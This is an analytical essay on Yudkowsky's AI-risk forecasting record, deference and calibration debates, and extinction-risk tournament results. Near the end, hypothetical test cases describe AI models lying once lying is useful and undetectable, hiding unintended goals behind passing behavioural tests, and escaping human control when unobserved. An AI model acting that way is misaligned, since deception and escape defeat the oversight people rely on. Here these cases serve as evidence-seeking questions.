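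By May 2022 Christiano was less sure whom to blame. He wrote that he had no clear idea why they hadn't found more bets, and that betting of this kind is "just generally really hard". He thought that if you bet in a hurry, you probably overlook some reason why your position is silly, and that your opponents choose the questions on which they think you are weakest. He also thought people find it easier to criticize someone for losing a bet than to boast about winning one, so both sides might end up worse off.

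Two theories can agree about the next five years and disagree about the eventual outcome, so Yudkowsky's explanation is not an excuse invented to avoid losing. But it contradicts his complaint that events keep surprising people like Christiano.

### The complaint about boasting

In April and May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions, twice moved their predicted date for an early form of general AI several years earlier. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for slowly revising their forecasts in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Jotto999 replied in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that Yudkowsky was implying he had a better record than theirs without having one.

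Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always says trouble is coming, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn prestige, a forecaster must record predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck. Yudkowsky could have put his own range of dates next to the crowd's in a few minutes.

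Yudkowsky had already explained why he did not name years. He feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and that short timelines would damage people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that practice improves stated probabilities, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research had found. The mental health reason is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", which told readers that humanity would probably not survive.

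Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thought the post was unfair because Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that the crowd should have moved earlier, because DeepMind's Gato, the system that prompted the second change, only combined published techniques. One of the forecasters defended the delay, saying that the question required a single system that could handle both language and games, and that he had doubted anyone would bother to build one. When DeepMind did, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

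Yudkowsky replied that he did have a successful prediction. In April he had asked what Metaculus's forecast would be in three years, which implied that its date would move again, and within a month it did. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong commenter, pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter gave an 80 per cent chance that the date for general AI would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, just because it jumped around so much. Even if Yudkowsky had been completely certain, he would have scored only 0.3 bits better than that commenter. The date kept jumping afterwards, and one Metaculus estimate went from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022.

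Rob Bensinger thought that Jotto999 had misread the claim. Yudkowsky had said that Metaculus was wrong about one very hard question, as a physicist might say of a question in physics, not that he could beat it in general. Bensinger agreed that nobody owed Yudkowsky much public credit, since he hadn't said clearly beforehand how far off the crowd was. But he thought that even a hundred old predictions about AI benchmarks would make up only 1 to 10 per cent of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about general AI.

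Christiano disputed that Yudkowsky's claim was so modest. He pointed to a long exchange in which Yudkowsky said the people persuaded by a certain kind of argument were the same ones who believed Hanson in 2008 and were then surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was claiming "not once but many times" to predict better than others, and using this to dismiss their arguments. Bensinger's defence fits the tweets about Metaculus but not that exchange.

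Others thought Yudkowsky had nothing to gain from scored forecasts, because everyone would be dead if he was right about AI, and people would call him a crank and stop listening if he got a date wrong. A critic answered that his name was already synonymous with AI doom, so being vague about dates did little to protect him. David Manheim, reviewing the post later, thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in the community had a significant scored record.

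### What a scored record could have settled

A scored record would have been a good test of Garfinkel's charge that Yudkowsky is overconfident, at least on ordinary questions. Of fifty forecasts made at 90 per cent, about five would have failed if he was well calibrated, and about fifteen if such forecasts came true only 70 per cent of the time. That difference is too large to put down to luck. The record could also have shown whether he saw AI progress coming before the crowd did.

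To measure this, Jotto999 suggested comparing a person's score on each question with the crowd's score at the moment the person made the forecast. The usual Metaculus ranking would have been a poor measure because it rewards people who answer many questions and keep updating their forecasts. Jotto999's method would have taken Yudkowsky much less time and distinguished foresight from diligence in answering and updating.

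Even an excellent record would have left Yudkowsky's confidence about extinction mostly untested. A forecaster who is right to be 99.5 per cent sure should be wrong about once in 200 such forecasts, while one who claims the same confidence but should be only 97 per cent sure will be wrong about six times. Telling these two forecasters apart takes hundreds of near-certain forecasts, but Yudkowsky says that he is rarely even 75 per cent sure of anything that isn't obvious.

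## How much a mixed record should change deference

Yudkowsky's record contains two clear misses from his youth, a modest win on the Olympiad, several lost bets and many remarks that nobody can score. People who agree on this still disagree about how much he should influence other people's beliefs. They argued about it in June 2022 in the comments on Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Richard Ngo was Garfinkel's most persistent critic there, and Rohin Shah was Ngo's.

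### Three answers

Garfinkel wanted readers to give Yudkowsky no extra weight. He explained in the comments that readers should not give Yudkowsky much more weight than each of the next dozen people they might consult, and that they should allow for an upward bias in Yudkowsky's estimates. In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested relying on the average view of smart people who have studied the subject. He warned that this average may also be too high, presumably because people who find AI frightening are more likely to study it.

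Ngo called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he wanted to correct for that and then give a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's worldview (a connected set of beliefs that someone could act on as a whole), because he considers Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers on a very hard topic. Ngo thought most people in effective altruism should listen to Yudkowsky more than they do, because it is hard to see in hindsight how badly they would have done at inventing the arguments themselves. He thought deference mainly helps people choose which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities seldom matter.

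Shah found this too focused on research. Someone looking for new ideas can ignore exact probabilities, but a funder deciding whether to move nearly all the money for preventing pandemics into AI can't. His other examples included what newcomers to AI safety should read first, and whether to work on technical alignment or try to create a culture of secrecy inside AI companies. Shah thinks Yudkowsky's probabilities are far too high, but he said that if he had no expertise of his own, he would be inclined to give substantial weight to Yudkowsky's worldview without Ngo's correction.

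Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought people deferred too much to everybody. He wanted them to defer much less overall but give Yudkowsky a large share of the deference that remained, which could easily leave Yudkowsky with less influence. For example, if deference accounts for 60 per cent of a reader's beliefs and Yudkowsky gets 30 per cent of that, he accounts for 18 per cent of the total. If deference falls to 30 per cent and his share rises to 40 per cent, he accounts for 12 per cent.

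### A twofold change or a five-thousandfold one

Ngo and Shah tried to settle the matter with numbers. One of Shah's examples was a possible organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. Ngo reasoned that its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims behind his research. He supposed that Yudkowsky puts the chance of that at 90 per cent and that Ngo himself and every other researcher put it at 10. His calculation went like this:

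1. Assume that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, which turns 0.9 into 0.45.
2. Give the corrected figure 30 per cent of the weight and everyone else's figure 70 per cent.
3. The result is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2.

If Yudkowsky counted as one researcher among many, the figure would stay near 0.1. The dispute with Garfinkel would therefore change the organisation's estimated value by a factor of two, which Ngo considered small compared with the other uncertainties in making grants.

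Shah got far larger differences. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity does little for the long-term future if AI wipes out humanity anyway, so he multiplied the value of pandemic prevention by the chance of surviving AI. He used 99.99 per cent for Yudkowsky's probability of doom, a figure he had heard second-hand.

| Probability of AI doom | Chance that humanity survives AI | Value of the pandemic work, compared with 50% doom |
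|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | the same |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 10 times lower |
| 99.5% | 1 in 200 | 100 times lower |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 times lower |

It is unclear which row applies to Yudkowsky. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered estimate was below 99.99 percent. Another participant guessed about 95 percent, and said that Yudkowsky tends to quote 99.99 percent for doom "without miracles", which assumes that none of his claims is too pessimistic. Yudkowsky later gave The New York Times a figure of 99.5 percent.

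The two calculations disagree because Shah multiplies by one person's probability, while Ngo divides influence among several people. Yudkowsky has 30 per cent of the influence in Ngo's sum, so even if he were completely certain and nobody corrected him, the total would only reach 0.37. Shah's figure of 5,000 applies to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's probability outright. If that person gave Yudkowsky 30 per cent of the weight and the rest to people who say 50 per cent, the average chance of surviving AI would be about 35 per cent, and the pandemic work would lose less than a third of its value.

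The method of averaging also changes the result. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which lowers the estimated chance of survival to about 6 per cent, so the pandemic work loses seven-eighths of its value. This method gives one very extreme probability far more influence, so anyone who uses it should first check that the extreme forecaster is well calibrated.

Ngo also objected that Shah took Yudkowsky's view of the danger but not his view of the remedies. Suppose a donation would cut the risk from pandemics by a tenth of a percentage point in a world that survives AI. If the chance of AI doom is 99.99 per cent, the donation cuts the overall risk by only 0.00001 percentage points. If Yudkowsky thinks the same money spent on AI safety would cut the risk by the same amount, the donor has no reason to move it. His pessimism about AI favours spending on AI safety only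 if he thinks the spending would help.

Shah objected that Ngo's method would work badly for ordinary charity. Suppose one person is 70 per cent sure that the advocates of deworming children are right, and another is 50 per cent sure. By Ngo's reasoning they disagree by a factor of only 1.4, although one charity can do many times as much good as another. Shah thought people should compare two actions, and that such comparisons often differ by factors of ten or more. In the case of Yudkowsky's health, he guessed that Yudkowsky might expect to cut the risk by 10 percentage points if he had more energy, and expect the rest of the field to cut it by no more than 0.01 points. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

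It turned out that Ngo wanted to work out what each worldview recommends and divide resources between the recommendations, rather than blend probabilities. Shah accepted this as a reasonable model and agreed that most of his own calculations didn't apply to it. Suppose a donor has $100 million, Yudkowsky would spend none of it on pandemics, and the donor's other advisers would spend 40 per cent. If the donor raises Yudkowsky's share of the money from 10 to 30 per cent, the pandemic budget falls from $36 million to $28 million.

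But Shah pointed out that the weights still matter a lot in this model. If Yudkowsky's share goes from 10 to 20 per cent, his worldview gets twice the resources. Ngo answered that people working on alignment had more money than they knew how to spend. Shah replied that people are a resource too, since a community that doubles Yudkowsky's weight would send 20 per cent of its newcomers to MIRI's fellowships instead of 10. Shah is right, so Garfinkel's question is worth asking even for someone who accepts Ngo's model.

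### Originality and calibration

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original but denied that this makes his probability estimates unusually reliable. He thought the community had moved on from asking whether to take AI risk seriously to asking how large the risk is.

Ngo's position is stronger than Garfinkel allowed, because an overconfident person can still improve other people's forecasts. Suppose a bold forecaster makes 20 strange claims, gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true, and is right about five. Cautious people give each claim 5 per cent. A reader who has learned how often the bold forecaster's 90 per cent claims are right gives each one 25 per cent. The table shows the total log scores, in bits lost.

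| Forecaster | Probability given to each claim | Bits lost over 20 claims (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | 90% | 50.6 |
| Cautious people | 5% | 22.7 |
| Reader who corrects the bold forecaster | 25% | 16.2 |

The reader who listens to the bold forecaster does best, even though the forecaster's own score is by far the worst. His strange claims come true five times as often as cautious people expect, and someone who gave him a low weight just because of his score would lose that information.

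It is hard to know how large the correction should be. The reader in the example has 20 results to learn from, but Yudkowsky has made only a handful of dramatic forecasts that anyone can check. Ngo's factor of two was therefore an illustration, and nobody can say whether the right factor is 1.2 or 20. Halving 99.5 per cent gives about 50 per cent, but if Yudkowsky's dramatic claims came true as rarely as those in the example, the corrected figure would be 25 per cent.

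One commenter thought that from about 2004 to 2014 no one in the world was better to listen to on AI risk than Yudkowsky (he later put Nick Bostrom slightly ahead), and that Yudkowsky had stayed in the top ten since. But he advised readers to accept "we're probably doomed" and not the 99 per cent figure. So even Yudkowsky's admirers in this dispute mostly recommended his ideas, or the direction of his views, but not the probability he is famous for.

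Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that an average of many experts often beats the best individual among them. So even if Yudkowsky is the best single forecaster on the subject, anyone who gives him more influence than all the other experts combined needs evidence that he outperforms the group, which is much harder to show.

### People who have made no bold claims

Ngo also argued that if readers keep giving less weight to people who make big claims, cherry-picked examples will eventually leave the innovators with no influence.

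A fair comparison judges people on the same questions, whether or not they published forecasts. Someone who said nothing about nanotechnology at the time presumably expected nothing to happen, and should get credit for that implied forecast. Similarly, someone who gave no thought to AI in 2000 should be marked down for missing the subject. Counting only published errors leaves out both the credit and the penalty.

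But readers know little about the judgement of someone who has never said anything that could turn out wrong, so they should keep whatever trust they began with. Someone with two confident misses may deserve less trust than that. Ngo's "price of entry" argument explains why innovators make errors, but not why they should make them confidently. Yudkowsky could have warned about nanotechnology just as early while giving a much wider range of dates for it.

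### Being early and being reliable

Yudkowsky's defenders often cite how early he was to worry about AI risk. Garfinkel meant his comparison with the laboratory-leak theory of Covid to weaken this argument. He also argued that the person who first developed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when others dismissed it, would not necessarily be the best judge today of whether it is true. Garfinkel still thought pioneers deserve somewhat more deference, other things being equal.

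Garfinkel also thought latecomers had an advantage, because someone who dismissed an idea and later accepted it has shown a willingness to change their mind, which a pioneer has had less occasion to show. His example was Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk, later came to accept it, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Gwern took Karnofsky's change of mind as strong evidence for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel agreed that it was evidence for Yudkowsky's ideas, but did not see it as a reason to trust Yudkowsky's risk estimate more than Karnofsky's.

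Garfinkel also imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50. That shift wouldn't have shown that 50 was ever reasonable. The five years have now passed without such a war, so someone who had said 3 per cent would score nearly one bit better (0.97/0.50) than the person who said 50. Similarly, if most of the growing number of people who worry about AI have moved from 1 per cent to 10 or 20, that supports Yudkowsky against those who said 1, but it doesn't support an estimate of 99.5.

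Mathers added that a general bias towards expecting doom would also help a person find neglected dangers, because that person would spend more time looking for them. Someone can therefore be the first to find a real danger and still exaggerate its probability. Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky had warned about only two technologies, and that it was reasonable to worry about both. Two cases are too few to show whether Yudkowsky has such a bias.

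An early forecast counts for more if it is compared with what other people thought at the time. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the "most realistic estimate" for self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020. A commenter who expected this in the 2020s guessed that Yudkowsky had given it about a 15 per cent chance of happening between 2025 and 2030, when even his more thoughtful contemporaries would have said 1 per cent. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be 15, or 3.9 bits of evidence. This is probably too generous, since by 2001 he was calling 2025 absurdly late. If he gave those years only 2 per cent, he would gain one bit. Either way, the credit would be for a forecast about when AI arrives.

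### A person's own model and an all-things-considered view

A stated probability may reflect only the speaker's own model of the subject, or it may be an all-things-considered credence, which also accounts for the views of people who disagree. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky nearly always gives the first and that most other researchers give the second. If so, the others would sound more moderate even if their own models were just as extreme, and Yudkowsky might look overconfident only because he doesn't average his view with other people's.

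Ngo has a good reason to want people to publish their own models. If everyone keeps reporting an average of everyone else's opinions, the community can end up agreeing without anybody having looked at the evidence. He and Garfinkel would both learn more from a researcher who reports both estimates, as in "my own model gives 80 per cent, but I'd bet at 40".

But his point can also be a reason to give Yudkowsky less weight. Suppose five researchers study a risk separately. Vera's model gives 90 per cent and the other four models each give 20. If all five researchers average the models, each reports 34. Now suppose Vera reports her own 90 while the others still report 34. A newcomer who averages the five reports gets 45, because Vera's model counts once in her own report and again in the other four. Her model gets 36 per cent of the weight instead of 20. Many AI safety researchers have already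 moved their forecasts towards Yudkowsky's, so a newcomer who averages his own number with theirs may be counting him twice.

Based on his own model, Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a probability of about 15 or 20 per cent, up from 10 earlier in the conversation. His all-things-considered estimate was about the same, because deferring to Yudkowsky roughly cancelled out deferring to all the people who think Yudkowsky is completely wrong.

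### Good advice and accurate beliefs

Late in the exchange, Ngo argued instead that readers should weight people by how well their past advice would have worked out, and treat the accuracy of their beliefs only as a clue to that. In his example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil might have foreseen that computing power would drive AI progress, but if he also believed that individuals can't affect the future, his foresight wouldn't help someone choose what to do. Overconfidence often matters less for advice. A person who gives nanotechnology a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and a person who gives it 90 would probably both recommend working on its safety.

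Shah agreed that past advice would be the better guide if anyone could evaluate it. He and Ngo gave rough scores out of ten to the kinds of evidence a reader might use.

| Evidence about a person | How easy it is to judge (Shah) | How closely it tracks future usefulness (Shah) | How closely it tracks future usefulness (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
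| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | no mark, but easier to judge than Shah thinks |

Ngo thought Yudkowsky's impact was easy to judge, because he had mainly got people to start technical alignment work much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good, but he wasn't sure how much credit Yudkowsky deserved, because Bostrom might have published *Superintelligence* anyway and the computer scientist Stuart Russell might still have given talks on the problem. Shah had also heard machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk because of "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and he wondered whether forceful rhetoric had led people to work on the wrong problems.

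One of Yudkowsky's early mistakes also looks worse when he is judged by his advice instead of his forecasts. In 2000 he planned to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, which he now believes would have killed everyone if it had worked. As a forecast, the mistake was a wrong date that lowers his score by a few bits, but it may be the worst advice possible. He later reversed the advice himself.

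### Ngo's account of combining worldviews

A few weeks after the dispute, Richard Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, worked his position out in full. The usual method, which he attributes to Garfinkel among others, is to average people's probabilities and then decide. Ngo thinks this combines the views too early. He proposes these steps instead:

1. Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, judging by its past.
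2. Work out which decisions matter most from within each worldview.
3. Combine the advice into one plan, giving each worldview most influence over the decisions that matter most to it.

He compares this to a parliament whose delegates have votes in proportion to their weight and spend them on the issues they care about.

His best example is about applying to MIT. One adviser gives you a 90 per cent chance of getting in, but only a 10 per cent chance of being happy there if you went. Another gives you a 10 per cent chance of getting in and a 90 per cent chance of being happy there. Each adviser therefore sees a 9 per cent chance that you get in and are happy. Averaging their answers to each question separately gives 50 per cent for each, and so a 25 per cent chance that you get in and are happy. That is nearly three times either adviser's estimate, and both of them would tell you not to put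 much effort into the application.

Charitable foundations already do something similar. *Meta-rationality and frames*, a later essay by Ngo, cites Open Philanthropy, a large funder that divided its money among worldviews focused on causes such as animal welfare, climate change and AI risk, and compared grants only within each worldview. *The Train to Crazy Town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the main alternative, which is to weigh each option's stakes by the credibility of the theory behind them and perhaps go "all in" on the winner. The essay says this may suit ideal agents but is too risky for real people.

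Ngo responds to several objections. Two worldviews may recommend opposite actions, but he answers that real choices usually allow a compromise. People usually have less evidence about how advice worked out than about whether predictions came true, but he argues that a record of predictions can substitute for a record of advice. Delegates also need to understand one another to bargain well, although the method is meant for people who can't reconcile the worldviews. He answers that people find it natural to bargain in good faith even without a formal theory.

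The first of these objections has become more serious since MIRI made a global ban on superintelligence its main demand. A donor can divide a budget between Yudkowsky's priorities and Christiano's in proportion to the weight each view gets. A government could compromise by regulating AI without banning superintelligence, but Yudkowsky would see little value in that, because he thinks any policy that still lets somebody build superintelligence ends in the same catastrophe.

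The probability does matter for such a question, though its exact value perhaps matters less than Shah suggested. Suppose a ban would remove the risk from AI but sacrifice a tenth of the value of the future. The ban is then worth having if the chance of doom without it is above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent and a corrected 50 per cent would both justify it, as Ngo would expect, but Garfinkel's low-to-mid single digits would not. If the ban would sacrifice half the future's value, then at 50 per cent banning and not banning would be equally good.

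### Whether Soares is a second witness

One commenter on Garfinkel's post thought everybody had overlooked Soares, who came to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky, seemed no less capable, and had reached about the same probability of doom for about the same reasons. If the worry is that Yudkowsky is personally inclined to predict catastrophe, it should ease somewhat when a second careful person agrees with him.

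Somebody replied that Soares's agreement is hardly independent evidence, because MIRI would be unlikely to choose a director who disagreed. *Nate Soares*, an encyclopedia article, confirms that he became executive director shortly after joining. Suppose a capable outsider who studies the argument will accept it 60 per cent of the time if it is sound and 20 per cent if it isn't. The outsider's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if MIRI appoints only people who agree, its director will almost certainly agree whether or not the argument is sound, so the ratio is close to 1.

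The first commenter answered that Soares's job was irrelevant, since he is a talented researcher with his own detailed model. That is fair up to a point, because someone who accepted the argument before his appointment had reasons for doing so, and the appointment doesn't make those reasons worthless. MIRI also doesn't require all its staff to be nearly certain. Only five MIRI researchers answered an anonymous survey in 2021, and only two of them gave probabilities between 96 and 98 per cent.

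But a reader who uses Soares as evidence has to count everyone who studied the argument as closely as he did, including those who were not convinced. If 20 capable people had studied it, then under the invented figures above we would expect 12 to be convinced if the argument is sound and four if it isn't. Finding only three would count against the argument, however impressive those three were. Christiano and Ngo both know Yudkowsky's arguments well, and neither shares his near-certainty.

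Soares and Yudkowsky also share much of their reasoning, so a mistake in a central step would make both of them wrong. Soares has almost no scored forecasts, so readers can't check whether he is better calibrated than Yudkowsky. His agreement is some evidence that the argument can persuade a capable person who didn't invent it, but it adds very little support for a forecast of 99 per cent rather than 50.

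Oliver Habryka is a somewhat better source because he doesn't work at MIRI, though he runs a forum that Yudkowsky founded. In the same thread, he put the chance of AI doom above 50 per cent and wrote that many others in the field did too.

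## Whether near-term accuracy carries over to forecasts of extinction

Critics who cite the nanotechnology prediction and defenders who cite the Olympiad gold both assume that a person's accuracy on settled questions is a guide to their accuracy on whether AI will kill everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, describing knowledge of who predicts AI progress best as "a key input for weighting longer-horizon forecasts".

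How far past misses should lower an estimate of extinction depends on whether accuracy carries over. Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a sound judge or an overconfident one, and would put the chance of extinction at 60 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. The reader's estimate is therefore 35 per cent. If the reader then learns of old misses that an overconfident person is four times as likely to make, the chance that Yudkowsky is sound and the estimate of extinction both fall to 20 per cent. Another reader, who thinks misjudging the arrival of nanotechnology has nothing to do with misjudging the goals of an AI, would stay at 35 per cent however many misses there were, and the old predictions aren't enough to settle which reader is right.

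### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of the assumption so far began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the institute asked 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants worked in teams from June to October, wrote out their reasoning, and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another.

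Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that superforecasters and AI experts had not materially changed each other's views after four months of discussion. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. Extinction here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13 and 12 per cent.

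By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, as the probabilities they gave to the actual results show.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
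| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65, or six bits in the experts' favour. This overstates the evidence, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved and so are not independent.

Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had expected 0.32 and 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.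 Similarly, Yudkowsky expected both nanotechnology and AI to advance quickly, and so far only AI has.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change gets all of those right, and it would also be right about human extinction up to the point when extinction happened.

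A smaller experiment suggests that the superforecasters' trouble with AI wasn't due to chance. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both forecast scores that were too low, and the superforecasters were furthest off. In the second year the machine learning researchers improved, while the superforecasters kept underestimating. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the best calibrated forecasts. Skill at forecasting geopolitics evidently doesn't carry over completely to AI benchmarks, and moving from benchmarks to extinction is a much larger change of subject.

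### Accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had tended to give low estimates of extinction risk, or high ones, readers would have had some reason to lean the same way. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far gives "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible".

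This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use a forecasting record to argue for a high or low probability of doom. But it is weak evidence, because it rests on only thirty-eight questions, and someone can misjudge the price of hydrogen and still understand AI. Nobody knows yet which extinction estimates were right, so the tournament could only test whether people who were accurate on near-term questions tend to agree about extinction. They might have disagreed even if near-term accuracy does help people forecast extinction.

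It is reasonable to look only at the AI questions, where the experts did better and also gave higher estimates of the risk. But near-term accuracy can only shift weight between the estimates that people actually gave. If a reader trusted the two groups equally at first and then applied the whole factor of 65 in the experts' favour, the weighted average of the medians would be a 2.96 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The experts' success on benchmarks is a reason to take AI risk more seriously than the superforecasters did, but it does not support an estimate of 99.5 per cent.

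The organisers also looked for good judges by scoring participants on how well they predicted one another's answers to questions about the years after 2030, since the outcomes would not be known for years. The superforecasters who did best at this gave a median extinction risk of 0.088 per cent, lower than superforecasters as a whole, and the best experts gave 0.24 per cent. If the skill reflects good judgement, this supports the sceptics. But only five experts were in that group, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may just mean that they knew one another's habits.

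### The Olympiad figures side by side

Yudkowsky's 16 per cent chance of Olympiad gold looks very good beside the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent, with a likelihood ratio of about 7, or 2.8 bits, in his favour. Christiano's 8 per cent also beats the superforecasters' figure, by 1.8 bits, and nearly matches the experts' 8.6 per cent.

The bet and the tournament asked slightly different questions, however. The bet covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025, whereas tournament participants gave a range of dates for the first gold, so their percentages are presumably the share of each group's range that fell in 2025 or earlier. The tournament's forecasts also became final on 31 October 2022, after that year's contest, so its participants had three contests left to consider.

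Excluding the 2022 contest makes little difference, because hardly anyone expected AI to win it. The later date should have helped the tournament's forecasters, since by then public forecasts predicted an AI gold much sooner than before. The precise conditions for a win matter more, because Yudkowsky had set aside the rule about publishing the program in advance, and a forecaster who assumed stricter rules could reasonably give a much lower probability. Yudkowsky probably did beat the superforecasters by a wide margin, but 2.8 bits is only a rough figure.

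Yudkowsky's probability of an Olympiad gold was less than twice the experts', but his probability of extinction is more than 30 times the AI experts' median. People can nearly agree about the next few years of AI and still disagree widely about whether it will kill everyone.

### Theories that agree until the end

Suppose two theories of AI give the same probability to everything that could happen before superintelligence arrives. One predicts that everyone will then die, and the other predicts that nearly everyone will be fine. Both give a 16 per cent chance to an Olympiad gold, 70 per cent to a certain benchmark score and 30 per cent to a serious accident. If all three happen, the combined likelihood ratio is

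0.16/0.16 × 0.70/0.70 × 0.30/0.30 = 1.

A reader who began at even odds between the theories is still at even odds. Another five hundred results would not change that, provided the theories also make the same predictions about which results tend to occur together.

Yudkowsky described roughly this situation when he and Christiano had trouble finding bets. It means that critics can't fairly say his theory has failed tests, but also that his win on the Olympiad can't support the theory. The win can still count as evidence of his skill as a forecaster, but a reader who uses it to judge his extinction forecast again has to assume that the skill carries over.

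### Events that could separate optimists from pessimists

The two theories can still be compared if they make different predictions about something that could happen earlier. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people look for such events. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for the questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether AI would be able to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The two groups' views on the risk still didn't converge.

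Other candidates follow from the arguments about whether good behaviour counts:

- Engineers train a model to be honest, then make it far more capable and give it tasks unlike any in its training. An optimist expects the honesty to last. A pessimist expects it to break down as soon as lying becomes useful and hard to detect.
- Researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings and inspect several models that have passed every behavioural test. A pessimist expects them to find goals that nobody intended.
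- An AI gets a real opportunity to escape human control, with no sign that anyone is testing it. An optimist expects it to do nothing.

To be useful, each of these needs a date, a judge and a probability from both sides. Even then, one event can move a confident person only so far. By the rules of probability, the chance of doom after an event can't be more than the chance of doom beforehand divided by the chance of the event:

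P(doom | event) ≤ P(doom) / P(event).

If a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and the chance that an AI will spread by itself at 5 per cent, seeing an AI do so can raise the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe to at most 2.4 per cent. That one event could raise the estimate to the worried group's 20 per cent only if the sceptic had given it a chance of 0.6 per cent or less.

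The same limit applies to Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent and the chance of survival at 0.5 per cent. A reassuring result that he had thought 10 per cent likely could raise his estimate of survival to 5 per cent at most, so he would still be at least 95 per cent sure of doom. The limit no longer holds if a shock makes someone abandon their whole model, as sometimes happens. But it helps explain why careful people can discuss the evidence for months and hardly change their estimates.

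### Doom forecasts that failed

Many people dismiss the MIRI forecast with the simpler argument that prophets have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, so Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong too.

Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so any list of such forecasts that a person can read will contain only failures. This is true whether extinction is nearly impossible or humanity has been lucky, and the list would look the same whether or not the latest forecast is right.

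Survival can still be evidence against a forecast of extinction. Suppose a man survives ten rounds of Russian roulette with a revolver that, according to his friend, has bullets in five of its six chambers. If the friend was telling the truth, the odds against this were about 60 million to one. The man can only think about it because he lived, but he should still strongly suspect that his friend was lying. Similarly, humanity's survival counts against anyone who was sure that the world would end in 1999, but not against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives no date.

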